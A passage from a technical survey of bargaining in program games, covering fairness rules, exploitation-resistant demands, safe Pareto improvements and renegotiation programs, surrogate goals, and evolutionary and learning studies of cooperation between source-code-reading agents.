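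The researchers scored each pair of separately trained agents from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best outcome under one of the rules). Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that penalised inequality scored 0.95. When an agent that maximised the total met one that penalised inequality, the score fell to 0.12. The agents classified some of each other's attempts at a fair outcome as defection and punished them. Swapping the two rules between the players raised the score to 0.92, presumably because each agent then followed the rule that was better for the other, so their demands were compatible.

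These scores come from small learning agents in simple games, so they only illustrate the problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues later studied it in program games, where programs can make incompatible demands, and looked for programs that can renegotiate after a failure. Designers of AI systems still make different choices about fairness. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) builds the Nash solution into a system for AI-mediated negotiation. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) calls fairness "context dependent" and compares four solutions instead of settling on one.

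### Accepting a range of outcomes

One remedy is for a program to accept more than one idea of fairness. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of welfare measures, one of which it follows at first. If its opponent seems to be following a different measure, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as real defection. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the agent that penalised inequality used this method, and 0.91 when the agent that maximised the total used it.

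In our example, player 2's program could accept any efficient target that gives player 1 between 5 and 6.67. If player 1 sincerely follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, the players get (6.67, 3.33) and waste nothing. But if player 1 expects player 2 to submit such a program, he has an incentive to demand 6.67 even if he doesn't think it is fair. Player 2 can therefore lose at most the width of the range to exploitation, which is 1.67 here.

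If both programs accept both rules, they need a way to choose one, such as a shared coin toss. The table shows the average payoffs when each player can either be flexible or insist on her favourite rule.

| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists on Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is flexible | 5.83, 4.17 | 5, 5 |
| Player 1 insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.67, 3.33 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken. Each player does best to insist if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists, so a player who is expected to be flexible gives her opponent a reason to insist. The players now disagree about who should be flexible instead of about which outcome to choose.

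### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

A program can also accept an unfair demand with a probability low enough that the other player does better by making a fair one. Suppose the players have 10 to divide and player 2 thinks 5 each is fair. If player 1 demands 6, player 2's program accepts with probability p and otherwise punishes him, leaving both with 0. If p is just under 5/6, player 1 averages 6p, which is slightly less than the 5 he would get by asking for an equal split. Player 2 averages about 3.33, instead of the 0 she would get by always refusing the demand.

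The program accepts any demand d greater than 5 with probability just under 5/d. The driver uses the same method, with 3 as the fair payoff, when swerving slightly less than three-quarters of the time against an opponent who always dares.

The method developed from a proposal in Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which did not use lotteries. His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other player also gets less than you think is fair. In his example, two players who can read each other's source code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. You consider 12 each fair, but the other player offers a bargain that gives you 9 and them 14. Under his principle, you should refuse, even though 9 is more than the 8 you would get if you both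 always defected, because otherwise everyone who can read your code will make you the same offer.

Suppose the other player honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. You should refuse that too, but you could accept (10, 11). She then gets 11 instead of the 12 she would have got by accepting your idea of fairness, so she gains nothing by holding a more self-serving one. Each player can prepare a list of outcomes that starts with the one she considers fair and gets steadily worse for both, and the players settle on an outcome that both lists allow. Yudkowsky later added the lottery, which creates such outcomes on average even when the game doesn't offer any.

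A 2017 follow-up, *Cooperative Oracles*, turns this into a general procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which she doesn't consider herself exploited, and they play an outcome that is efficient among those in every player's set. In one example, mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 1, but each thinks that she deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each lets the other have at most 0.8, and lowers that limit by 0.1 for every unit by which her own payoff falls short of 1.1. Because of their self-serving views, the two players end up with about 0.77 each, 0.23 less than they would get from mutual cooperation.

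With the same penalty of 0.1, the players in our main example would get about (4.81, 3.15). A smaller penalty brings them closer to (5, 3.33), where each player gets exactly what the other thinks she deserves. One reply to Yudkowsky's post proposes dropping the penalty to reach this point. Another objects that each player would then get the same payoff however little she allowed the other, so slight ill will or a small error could leave the other with almost nothing. Even a small penalty gives each player a reason to allow the other more.

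A general result by Stastny and colleagues implies that the players can't do better than (5, 3.33) if two programs that follow the same rule are always in equilibrium. Suppose player 1's Kalai–Smorodinsky program could earn more than 5 against player 2's Nash program. Two Nash programs give player 1 only 5, so he would gain by switching, and the two Nash programs wouldn't be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2's Nash program can't earn more than 3.33 against player 1's Kalai–Smorodinsky program. Players who honestly disagree about which rule to use therefore waste at least 1.67 of the available 10, unless one of them is willing to be exploitable.

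The table compares three ways player 2's program might respond when player 1 demands 6.67. The last column shows how much player 1 gains by demanding 6.67 instead of 5.

| Player 2's program | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Accepts with probability just under 3/4 | just under 5 | about 2.5 | just under 0 |
| Accepts any demand up to 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

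The lottery protects player 2 from exploitation, but on average she gets 0.83 less than she would by accepting the demand. If she made the demand instead, she would ask for 5, and player 1, who thinks she deserves 3.33, would accept with probability just under 2/3, so both would average about 3.33.

The deterrent works only if a refusal leaves the player who made the demand worse off. Yudkowsky warns that a worse deal is no penalty for someone who can get the same offer again elsewhere. A second chance with the same opponent causes a similar problem. If player 1 could demand 9 and, after a refusal, settle for 5, he would average 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9 ≈ 7.2. Player 2's program would have to respond to player 1's whole plan rather than to each demand separately.

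### Threats and the disagreement point

We have assumed so far that both players get 0 if they fail to agree. A player who can change these payoffs can change what counts as fair.

Suppose player 1 acquires a punishment that doesn't lower his own payoff but leaves player 2 with −5, so the disagreement point moves to (0, −5). The Nash solution maximises x(y + 5), where y is player 2's payoff, and gives (7.5, 2.5). The egalitarian solution is the same because each player gains 7.5, and so is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because the most either player could gain is now 10. The three rules now agree, but player 2 gets less than she did under any of them before, and player 1 never has to carry out the punishment.

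If programs use the punishments themselves as the disagreement point, players have a reason to look for punishments that hurt their opponents more than themselves. Using minimax values instead doesn't solve the problem, because a new way to hurt a player can also lower her minimax value.

A Nash equilibrium of the base game is harder to manipulate as a disagreement point. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where players can attack each other, the only equilibrium is still mutual defection, so the disagreement point stays at (1, 1). Yudkowsky also uses this baseline. If bargaining fails, a player should do worse than in the Nash equilibrium only if her opponent does too, which rules out giving in to blackmail.

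But many games have more than one equilibrium. If the drivers in Chicken use the mixed equilibrium, with payoffs (2, 2), as the disagreement point, all three rules lead to (3, 3). If they use the equilibrium in which player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, every rule leaves them at (4, 1), because that outcome is already efficient. Drivers who want different outcomes can argue about the disagreement point instead.

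### Comparing one player's payoffs with another's

The egalitarian solution compares the players' gains, but payoffs have no common unit. Suppose we measure player 2's payoffs in units half as large, so that they all double. The efficient outcomes now run from (5, 10) to (10, 0), and the egalitarian solution gives each player 6.67. In the original units, that is (6.67, 3.33), the same as Kalai–Smorodinsky. So whether the egalitarian solution favors player 1 or player 2 depends on how we measure player 2's payoffs.

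Maximising the total has the same weakness. In the original units, every outcome between (5, 5) and (10, 0) has a total of 10, so they all tie. If we double player 2's payoffs, the rule selects (5, 5), and if we halve them, it selects (10, 0).

If players report their own payoffs, they can exploit the fairness rule by misreporting them. Under the egalitarian solution, player 1 can get 6.67 instead of 5 by halving all the payoffs he reports, because he then appears to gain less. Under a rule that maximises the total payoff, he would exaggerate them.

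Scaling both players' payoffs so that the most each can get is 1 removes this opportunity, but maximising the total can still produce extreme results. In Steinerberger's example, the efficient outcomes run from (0, 1) to (1, ε) for a tiny positive ε. The total is slightly higher at (1, ε) than anywhere else, so the rule gives player 1 almost everything, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay close to (0.5, 0.5).

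The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the units of each player's utility, so they are easier to write into a program. But they can't take into account that a gain may matter more to one player than to the other. Steinerberger imagines two people dividing a cake when one is hungrier. A rule that ignores units can't treat her hunger as a reason to give her more.

All these rules also assume that the programs know both players' payoffs. Reading an opponent's source code may reveal what her program will do but not what she wants. Stastny and colleagues give their agents full knowledge of each other's rewards but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, since people can have reasons to misreport their preferences. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) studies bargaining when each agent discloses only the direction in which it would like to change the joint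 decision. A simple rule based on these directions can lead to an unfair outcome even when the two agents' positions are symmetric.

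## Programs that renegotiate a failed outcome

Players who disagree about what is fair may never settle on one rule, so their programs can still make incompatible demands. Another way to limit the damage is to replace the resulting outcome with a less harmful one, without resolving the disagreement. This is the idea behind a safe Pareto improvement, a change to all players' programs that leaves every player at least as well off whatever the original programs were, and makes at least one player better off in some case.

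### A dispute without armies

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army.

| Demand Game | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
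|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland refrains, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland demands, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army, whatever the other does. If both have armies and both demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each.

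Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. The parliament doesn't know what the commission will do, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that it can't even assign probabilities to the commission's choices. The parliaments therefore can't tell whether a fixed agreement, such as a coin toss for the desert, would be better than letting the commissions decide.

They can still improve on the default. Both parliaments tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3, for example by docking the commissioners' pay. The commissions now face the same game as before with different labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how representatives play:

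- They never choose a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games with the same structure in the same way.

So if the commissions would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the new instructions |
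|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country is worse off in any row, so the parliaments can see that the change is safe without knowing the probabilities. If the commissions played the mixed equilibrium, in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise the other country could keep its army and invade. Programs that read each other can enforce this condition, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the result is a program equilibrium.

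Requiring an improvement to be safe can rule out commitments that would benefit both players on average. In another game, the representatives might reach (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, although the players could commit them to an outcome worth (3, 3). That commitment would raise each player's average payoff from 2 to 3, but it isn't safe, because player 1 would get 3 instead of 4 whenever the representatives would have reached (4, 0). In Chicken, the outcomes (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) are all efficient, so a safe improvement can replace only the crash.

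*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a designer who chooses which game other people will play. The designer could use it to compare two sets of rules that each have several equilibria, without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

### Which improvement to use

There may be more than one safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Suppose each country has a second way to demand the desert without an army, and Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully if both use it. Aliceland would then want instructions that replace war with this outcome, while Bobbesia would prefer the original ones. If each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other choosing the same improvement, they may still end up at war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

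They reply that a player can benefit without solving the problem, by accepting whichever improvement the other player demands. In disputes like this one, all the best improvements remove the war, so even the country that gives way gains. In a symmetric game, a symmetric improvement may also be an obvious choice. But a player who hopes for an improvement that is better for her still has a reason to hold out for it, just as she would in the original dispute.

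Another objection is that players may have reason to compare an improvement with more than the default. Aliceland, for example, might prefer to bind its commission to demand the desert with an army, hoping that Bobbesia will give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, attributes this objection to Oesterheld himself. One answer is to find an improvement that works for any programs the players might have chosen, including aggressive ones.

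### The renegotiation program

DiGiovanni and colleagues, who work at the same centre, construct such an improvement for program games in which each player submits the program that she expects to serve her best. A renegotiation program contains two parts: a default program, which could be any ordinary program, and a renegotiation function, which proposes a replacement for each outcome. The replacement must be at least as good for both players as the original outcome, and in some cases better for one of them. In slightly simplified notation, the program looks like this:

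```
1  if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
2      default := what the two default programs do against each other
3      if both programs propose the same replacement for default:
4          play my part of the replacement
5      else:
6          play my part of default
7  else:
8      play what my default program plays against the other program
```

In the Scheduling Game, two people meet only if their AI assistants choose the same slot. Suppose player 1's default program is "always slot 1", player 2's is "always slot 2", and both renegotiation functions replace any clash with slot 3. Each program identifies the other in line 1 and computes in line 2 that the defaults would clash, for payoffs of (0, 0). It confirms in line 3 that both functions propose slot 3 and chooses that slot in line 4, so the players meet and get 1 each.

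The table shows what happens if player 1 submits this program and player 2 tries various others.

| Player 2's program | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Default "always slot 2", proposes slot 3 | Both switch to slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| Default "always slot 2", proposes slot 2 | The proposals differ, so the defaults clash | 0, 0 |
| "Always slot 2", without renegotiation | The programs clash | 0, 0 |
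| "Always slot 1", without renegotiation | They meet in slot 1 | 3, 1 |

DiGiovanni and colleagues' first proposition is that adding the same renegotiation function to both players' programs is a safe Pareto improvement. This follows directly from the definitions, because the two programs either play the default outcome or replace it with one at least as good for both players.

### Why a player would agree to renegotiate

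The first proposition compares the outcomes when both players renegotiate and when neither does. But each player chooses her program alone and may worry that being willing to renegotiate will weaken her position. The second proposition addresses this worry under the assumption that players are certain renegotiation won't be punished. This means that if two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, each responds to the other as it would to the other's default program.

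Suppose player 1 is about to submit some ordinary program and considers using it as the default of a renegotiation program instead. There are three cases:

- Player 2's program doesn't renegotiate. By the assumption, it treats player 1's new program like the old one, so he gets the same payoff.
- Player 2's program renegotiates but proposes a different replacement. Both programs play their defaults, and he again gets the same payoff.
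- Player 2's program proposes the same replacement. He gets at least as much as before, and possibly more.

He never loses by making the change, and he expects to gain if he thinks the proposals might match and help him. If he is sure they won't, he is indifferent. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent player chooses to renegotiate, on the grounds that players like having more opportunities to coordinate.

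One argument for the no-punishment assumption is that it would be odd for a program to treat a renegotiation program worse when that program behaves no differently towards it. This is plausible for deliberate punishment, but a program can also violate the assumption by accident. The flexible program in the Scheduling Game gives way only if player 1's text is exactly "always slot 1". If player 1 wraps that text in a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches, so the flexible program chooses slot 2 and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. Player 2 could avoid this by making her program also give way to any renegotiation program whose default is "always slot 1", but player 1 has to trust that she has thought of it.

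The second proposition does not solve the selection problem either. It implies that each player will use some renegotiation function, but player 1 might propose replacing every clash with slot 1 while player 2 proposes slot 2. Each would then get 0, the same as if neither had offered to renegotiate.

### Accepting more than one outcome

To make agreement more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of replacements that its owner would accept. The programs then use a shared selection rule to choose an outcome that appears in both sets, and this outcome must be Pareto-efficient among those the sets share. If the sets have nothing in common, the programs play their defaults.

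A fixed set would create a new risk. Suppose that in the Scheduling Game both players would accept (2.4, 0.8), which they can reach by meeting in slot 1 with probability 0.8. If player 1 adds (1, 1) to his set in case player 2 turns out to be less generous, the rule might select (1, 1) instead, and he would lose 1.4. He would therefore like to offer (1, 1) only to opponents who would otherwise give him less. DiGiovanni and colleagues make this possible by letting each program's set depend on how the other program chooses its own set.

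The players still need to use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to fight over which one. If a rule favours player 2, player 1 can shrink his set until the rule has only one outcome to choose from. The players can reach the same outcomes under any rule by changing their sets. They therefore only need to choose the same rule, just as they only need to choose the same programming language.

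### The Pareto meet minimum

The main result concerns each player's lowest payoff across all Pareto-efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, a term they take from Rabin. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes run from (1, 4) through (3, 3) to (4, 1), so each driver's lowest payoff is 1 and the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). In the Scheduling Game it is also (1, 1), which the players get by meeting in slot 3.

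According to their third theorem, a player is always willing to let her opponent have at least this much. To see why, suppose both drivers in Chicken dare by default. Player 1 would accept only (4, 1) as a replacement for the crash, and player 2 would accept only (1, 4). No replacement is acceptable to both, so they crash and get 0.

Now player 1 adds every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and gives him between 1 and 4. None of these is better for player 2 than (4, 1), which he was already offering, so she has no reason to hold out for one. He is better off with any of them than with a crash. Player 2 likewise adds every outcome that gives him exactly 1 and gives her between 1 and 4. The two sets now share only (1, 1), so the programs play it.

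Player 1 would be less willing to add (3, 3). If player 2 knew that he would accept it, she could refuse (4, 1) and get 3 instead of 1. An offer of 1 gives her only what she could have had by conceding completely, so it doesn't reward her for refusing. Yudkowsky's proposal for bargaining between players with different ideas of fairness uses a similar principle.

In general, player 1 looks at the outcome that the programs would otherwise reach. He adds every outcome that gives him at least as much as that one, and at least his payoff at the Pareto meet minimum. Player 2's payoff stays the same if it is already at or above her minimum, and otherwise rises exactly to it. The proof that he can't lose by doing so uses three assumptions:

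- Neither player's program punishes the other's for using this kind of renegotiation.
- If player 1 adds these outcomes, player 2's set changes at most by gaining some of the same outcomes.
- If outcomes enter the overlap that both players like at least as much as the one the rule would have chosen, the new choice is at least as good for both.

The addition changes the outcome only if player 2's set contains some of the added outcomes, and then the new outcome is at least as good for player 1 as the old one. Player 1 is therefore willing to make the addition under any beliefs about player 2's program that satisfy the assumptions. If players break ties in favor of accepting more outcomes, both make the addition, and each gets at least their payoff at the Pareto meet minimum, even if they predict the other's program incorrectly.

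The second assumption is the weakest part of this argument. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts Lukas Finnveden's objection that the program offers its fallback too freely. Suppose player 2 had been willing to settle for (4, 1). Once she knows player 1's program will offer (1, 1) if she refuses, she loses nothing by refusing, since she gets 1 either way. She might refuse because a tougher program would earn more against other opponents. Player 1 then gets 1 instead of 4, so he has a reason not to make the offer.

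A natural fix is for player 1 to offer the fallback only if player 2's program doesn't bargain harder because of it. Player 2 would then lose the fallback by refusing (4, 1). The agenda describes this change as apparently straightforward, but nobody has yet proved that it works. It also wouldn't help against a player who bargains harder with anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, without looking at the details of their program.

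### Why the guarantee can't be higher

Players who have reached (1, 1) in Chicken could keep renegotiating, but this does not guarantee an efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds, each starting from the result of the one before. They prove (Proposition 5) that even if every round makes both players better off, the final result can be arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum.

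The reason is that each player may expect the other to make nearly all the concessions. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2's program will very probably end up accepting any outcome that gives player 1 at most 3.99. His best such outcome is (3.99, 1.02), which is on the line between (4, 1) and (3, 3), where raising player 2's payoff by 0.02 lowers his by 0.01. He therefore lets her payoff rise in small steps to 1.02 and no further. If player 2 believes the same about player 1's program, she lets his payoff rise only to 1.02. The players then improve a little in every round but finish with at most 1.02 each.

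The proposition covers non-zero-sum games in which at most one player can get her best feasible payoff and the players can reach every combination of payoffs between the Pareto meet minimum and the efficient outcomes. It shows that some beliefs lead to this result, but not that such beliefs are likely. If both drivers expect a more even compromise, they could accept larger sets and reach (3, 3).

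### When the guarantee is worth little

The guarantee's value depends on how bad complete surrender would be. Suppose two players can divide 10 however they like and get nothing if they disagree. Since (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both efficient, the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0), and the guarantee adds nothing to what they get by disagreeing. If disagreement instead led to a fight that left each with −5, the guarantee would save each player 5.

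In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (5, 0) and (0, 5) are efficient, so the Pareto meet minimum is again (0, 0), which is less than the 1 a player can secure by defecting. In the Demand Game, an armed country that invades an unarmed one gets 5, its highest possible payoff, while the other gets −5. This outcome is efficient, so the Pareto meet minimum is even lower, at (−5, −5). War gives each country −3, which is above this minimum, so the theorem doesn't rule out war, the outcome that Oesterheld and Conitzer's instructions prevent.

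This happens because the theorem includes every efficient outcome, even one that a player would never accept. Rabin's guarantee for players who talk before they act includes only efficient outcomes that are also Nash equilibria. In the Demand Game, those outcomes are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the guarantee would give each country at least 0 in equilibrium.

Chicken falls in between. A driver could get the guaranteed 1 by always swerving, but renegotiation lets her hold out for 4 without risking less than 1. The outcome (1, 1) is still wasteful. A shared lottery can produce it by having both drivers swerve with probability 1/3 and crash with probability 2/3.

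### Whether a safety net raises demands

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone at least as well off for any given set of original programs, but players who know that the improvement is available may choose different programs. For example, they may hold out more often if doing so becomes less risky.

Suppose both drivers in Chicken know that their programs will replace a crash with (1, 1), and their only choice is whether to dare or swerve by default.

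| Chicken with a safety net | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 dares | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |

Daring now gives a driver 4 instead of 3 if the other swerves, and the same 1 as swerving if the other dares. Renegotiation has removed the worst outcome, which was the only reason to swerve, so neither driver has anything to lose by daring. If both dare, they get 1 each, although they would average 2 in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken.

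The effect can also harm people who don't renegotiate. Suppose a driver thinks her opponent will dare with probability 0.6. Without renegotiation, she expects 1.8 from swerving and 1.6 from daring, so she swerves. If she thinks half of all opponents would replace a crash with (1, 1), she expects 1.9 from daring, so she dares. She then crashes 60 per cent of the time when she meets an opponent who doesn't renegotiate.

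A player may therefore agree to an improvement only if it doesn't encourage the other player to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two ways to define this condition. Under participation independence, a player makes the same demands whether or not her opponent takes part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, she makes the same demands as if she had known in advance that he wouldn't take part. The driver in the example dares against every opponent, so she satisfies participation independence even though the safety net has made her more aggressive. She violates foreknowledge independence, because she would have swerved if she had known that this opponent wouldn't renegotiate. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, where players submit programs independently, participation independence holds automatically. Whether players should also insist on foreknowledge independence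 is an open question.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's instructions avoid the problem in the Demand Game because the commissions still behave as if a clash cost them 3. They therefore have the same reasons to demand or refrain as before, even though the countries no longer suffer a war.

### Softening the crash without changing the incentives

Players who act for themselves have no representatives to instruct in this way. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) instead changes all the payoffs in proportion. The players first choose symbolic actions, or tokens, and binding commitments then determine what the tokens lead to in the real game.

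One example is a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 would always rather swerve, so she would never concede without being paid. But conceding produces a higher total payoff than any other outcome, so the players can agree on it if player 1 pays her enough.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
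|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1's token is to dare and player 2's is to swerve, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 gives her 3 of his payoff of 8. If both tokens are to dare, a shared lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average.

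Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves the difference between any two of a player's payoffs, so her preferences between actions stay the same. In both versions, a driver does best to dare if she thinks the other will dare with probability below 1/6, and to swerve if she thinks the probability is higher. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore expect the players to choose the same way in both versions. In every row, each player does at least as well in the new version as in the old one.

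This method doesn't work in every game. With the usual Chicken payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, mutual swerving gives the highest total, so both drivers' payoffs for that outcome have to stay at 3. Increasing the differences between payoffs would then lower the 1, and reducing them would lower the 4. The crash payoffs therefore have to stay at 0, even if the drivers can pay each other.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's most powerful method, an outside party buys a financial contract whose value depends on the tokens. With this method, safe improvements exist in essentially every game where the players' total payoff isn't constant. In their experiments on randomly generated games, payments between players made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods had.

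### Recognising another program's routine

Line 1 of the renegotiation program checks whether the other program also renegotiates. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume it can do so by comparing the other program's text with an agreed template. This is less fragile than CliqueBot's test, because the two players can use different default programs and propose different outcomes. But if the players write the renegotiation routine itself differently, each program may fail to detect the other's routine and play its default. The drivers then crash, although both were willing to renegotiate. Neither player gains from one template over another, so a published standard could solve this problem more easily than it could settle what each player should demand.

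It may be harder to check what a program would have done in other circumstances. To offer a fallback safely, player 1 needs to know whether the offer makes player 2's program bargain harder, which depends on how that program would have responded to a program that didn't make an offer. A program that can read and run its opponent's code can find this out, but this may be impossible for commitments that aren't written as code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements that rely only on commitments others can verify after the game.

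The Center on Long-Term Risk is also studying what it calls surrogate goals. Designers could make an AI system care about something harmless, so that an opponent will threaten that instead of something the system's owners value. If the system gives in to both kinds of threat equally often, the opponent has no reason to demand more, and any threat it carries out does less damage. The commissions in the Demand Game have something like a surrogate goal, since they treat a harmless clash as if it were a war. An opponent might have to verify only the system's goals, not how it would have responded to every other commitment.

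Timing may matter for surrogate goals. If a system already has a surrogate goal when it decides what to demand, it has something to lose if a threat succeeds, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If its designers fix the demands first and add the surrogate goal afterwards, they can demand more at little risk to themselves, and other players may then refuse to take part.

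## Which equilibria learning, evolution and language models reach

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs can sustain payoffs of (3, 3), (1, 1) and lopsided splits such as (4.25, 1.125). The outcome players reach depends on how they find their programs. Researchers have studied populations in which successful programs spread, players who learn in small steps, and language models that write and revise code. These studies all use symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs. They can show whether cooperation emerges, but they reveal little about unfair splits or conflicts over which efficient outcome to choose.

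### Populations of programs

Duclaux and colleagues compare eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect |
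| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise runs further tests |

The simulations use replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. Programs meet at random, and a program's share x_i of the population changes at the rate

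x_i × (program i's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

Suppose the population contains only FairBot, with share x, and DefectBot. FairBot gets 2 when it meets another FairBot and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2x. DefectBot always gets 0. FairBot's share therefore grows at the rate 2x²(1 − x), which is positive but small when FairBot is rare.

All 1,000 random starting populations that Duclaux and colleagues tested reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together. These three programs always cooperate with one another, so none has an advantage once the other programs have died out.

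FairBot can stop defectors from spreading through a population of cooperators. If a share c of the population is CooperateBot and the rest is FairBot, a newly arrived DefectBot averages a payoff of 3c, while the cooperators average 2. DefectBot can therefore spread only if CooperateBot makes up more than two-thirds of the population.

These results depend somewhat on the choice of programs. Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", one that cooperates with every program except FairBot and one that cooperates with every program except CupodBot. DefectBot gets 3 from the first troll, while FairBot gets 0. With the trolls added, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent, and 23 of the 1,000 were still defecting when the simulation ended. The share returned to 100 per cent when they also added CIMCIC, another program that searches for proofs, and its mirror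 image.

The outcomes of two match-ups, FairBot against DBot and FairBot against EBot, depend on an unsolved problem about proof length. The main results assume that FairBot fails to find the proof it needs. If it finds the proof, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation and the rest remain at mutual defection.

### Programs that know less about each other

Duclaux and colleagues also vary how much each program learns about its opponent. A program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might face, instead of the opponent's text. The probabilities are higher for the true opponent and for programs similar to it, either in behaviour or in source code.

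The transparency level t measures how much of the uncertainty about the opponent this information removes on average. At t = 0 it removes none, and at t = 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with under full information, so a higher α means more caution.

The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

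| Caution α | Resemblance based on behaviour | Resemblance based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At and above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium there, so evolution selected the better of the two. Below these levels, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

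Cooperation needs some transparency, so that players cannot defect unnoticed. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other program observes, the pure equilibria of the program game produce only pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

The single threshold at each level of caution also depends on the assumption about FairBot's proofs. Under the alternative assumption, cautious programs can sustain full cooperation at some low levels of transparency, lose it at intermediate levels and regain it at high ones.

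### Learning in small steps

In *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), Todorov, ten Napel and Müller replace programs with numbers that both players can see. Each player i chooses a parameter θ_i between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability

p_i = σ(θ_i + γθ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The coupling γ sets how strongly player i's behaviour responds to player j's parameter. Each player repeatedly adjusts her own parameter in the direction that raises her payoff.

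Suppose both parameters start at 0, so each player cooperates half the time. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 if the other cooperates and by 1 if the other defects, an average of 1.5. The other's cooperation raises her payoff by 3 if she cooperates and by 4 if she defects, an average of 3.5. When she raises her parameter slightly, the other's probability of cooperating rises γ times as much as her own. She therefore gains if 3.5γ > 1.5, which means γ > 3/7.

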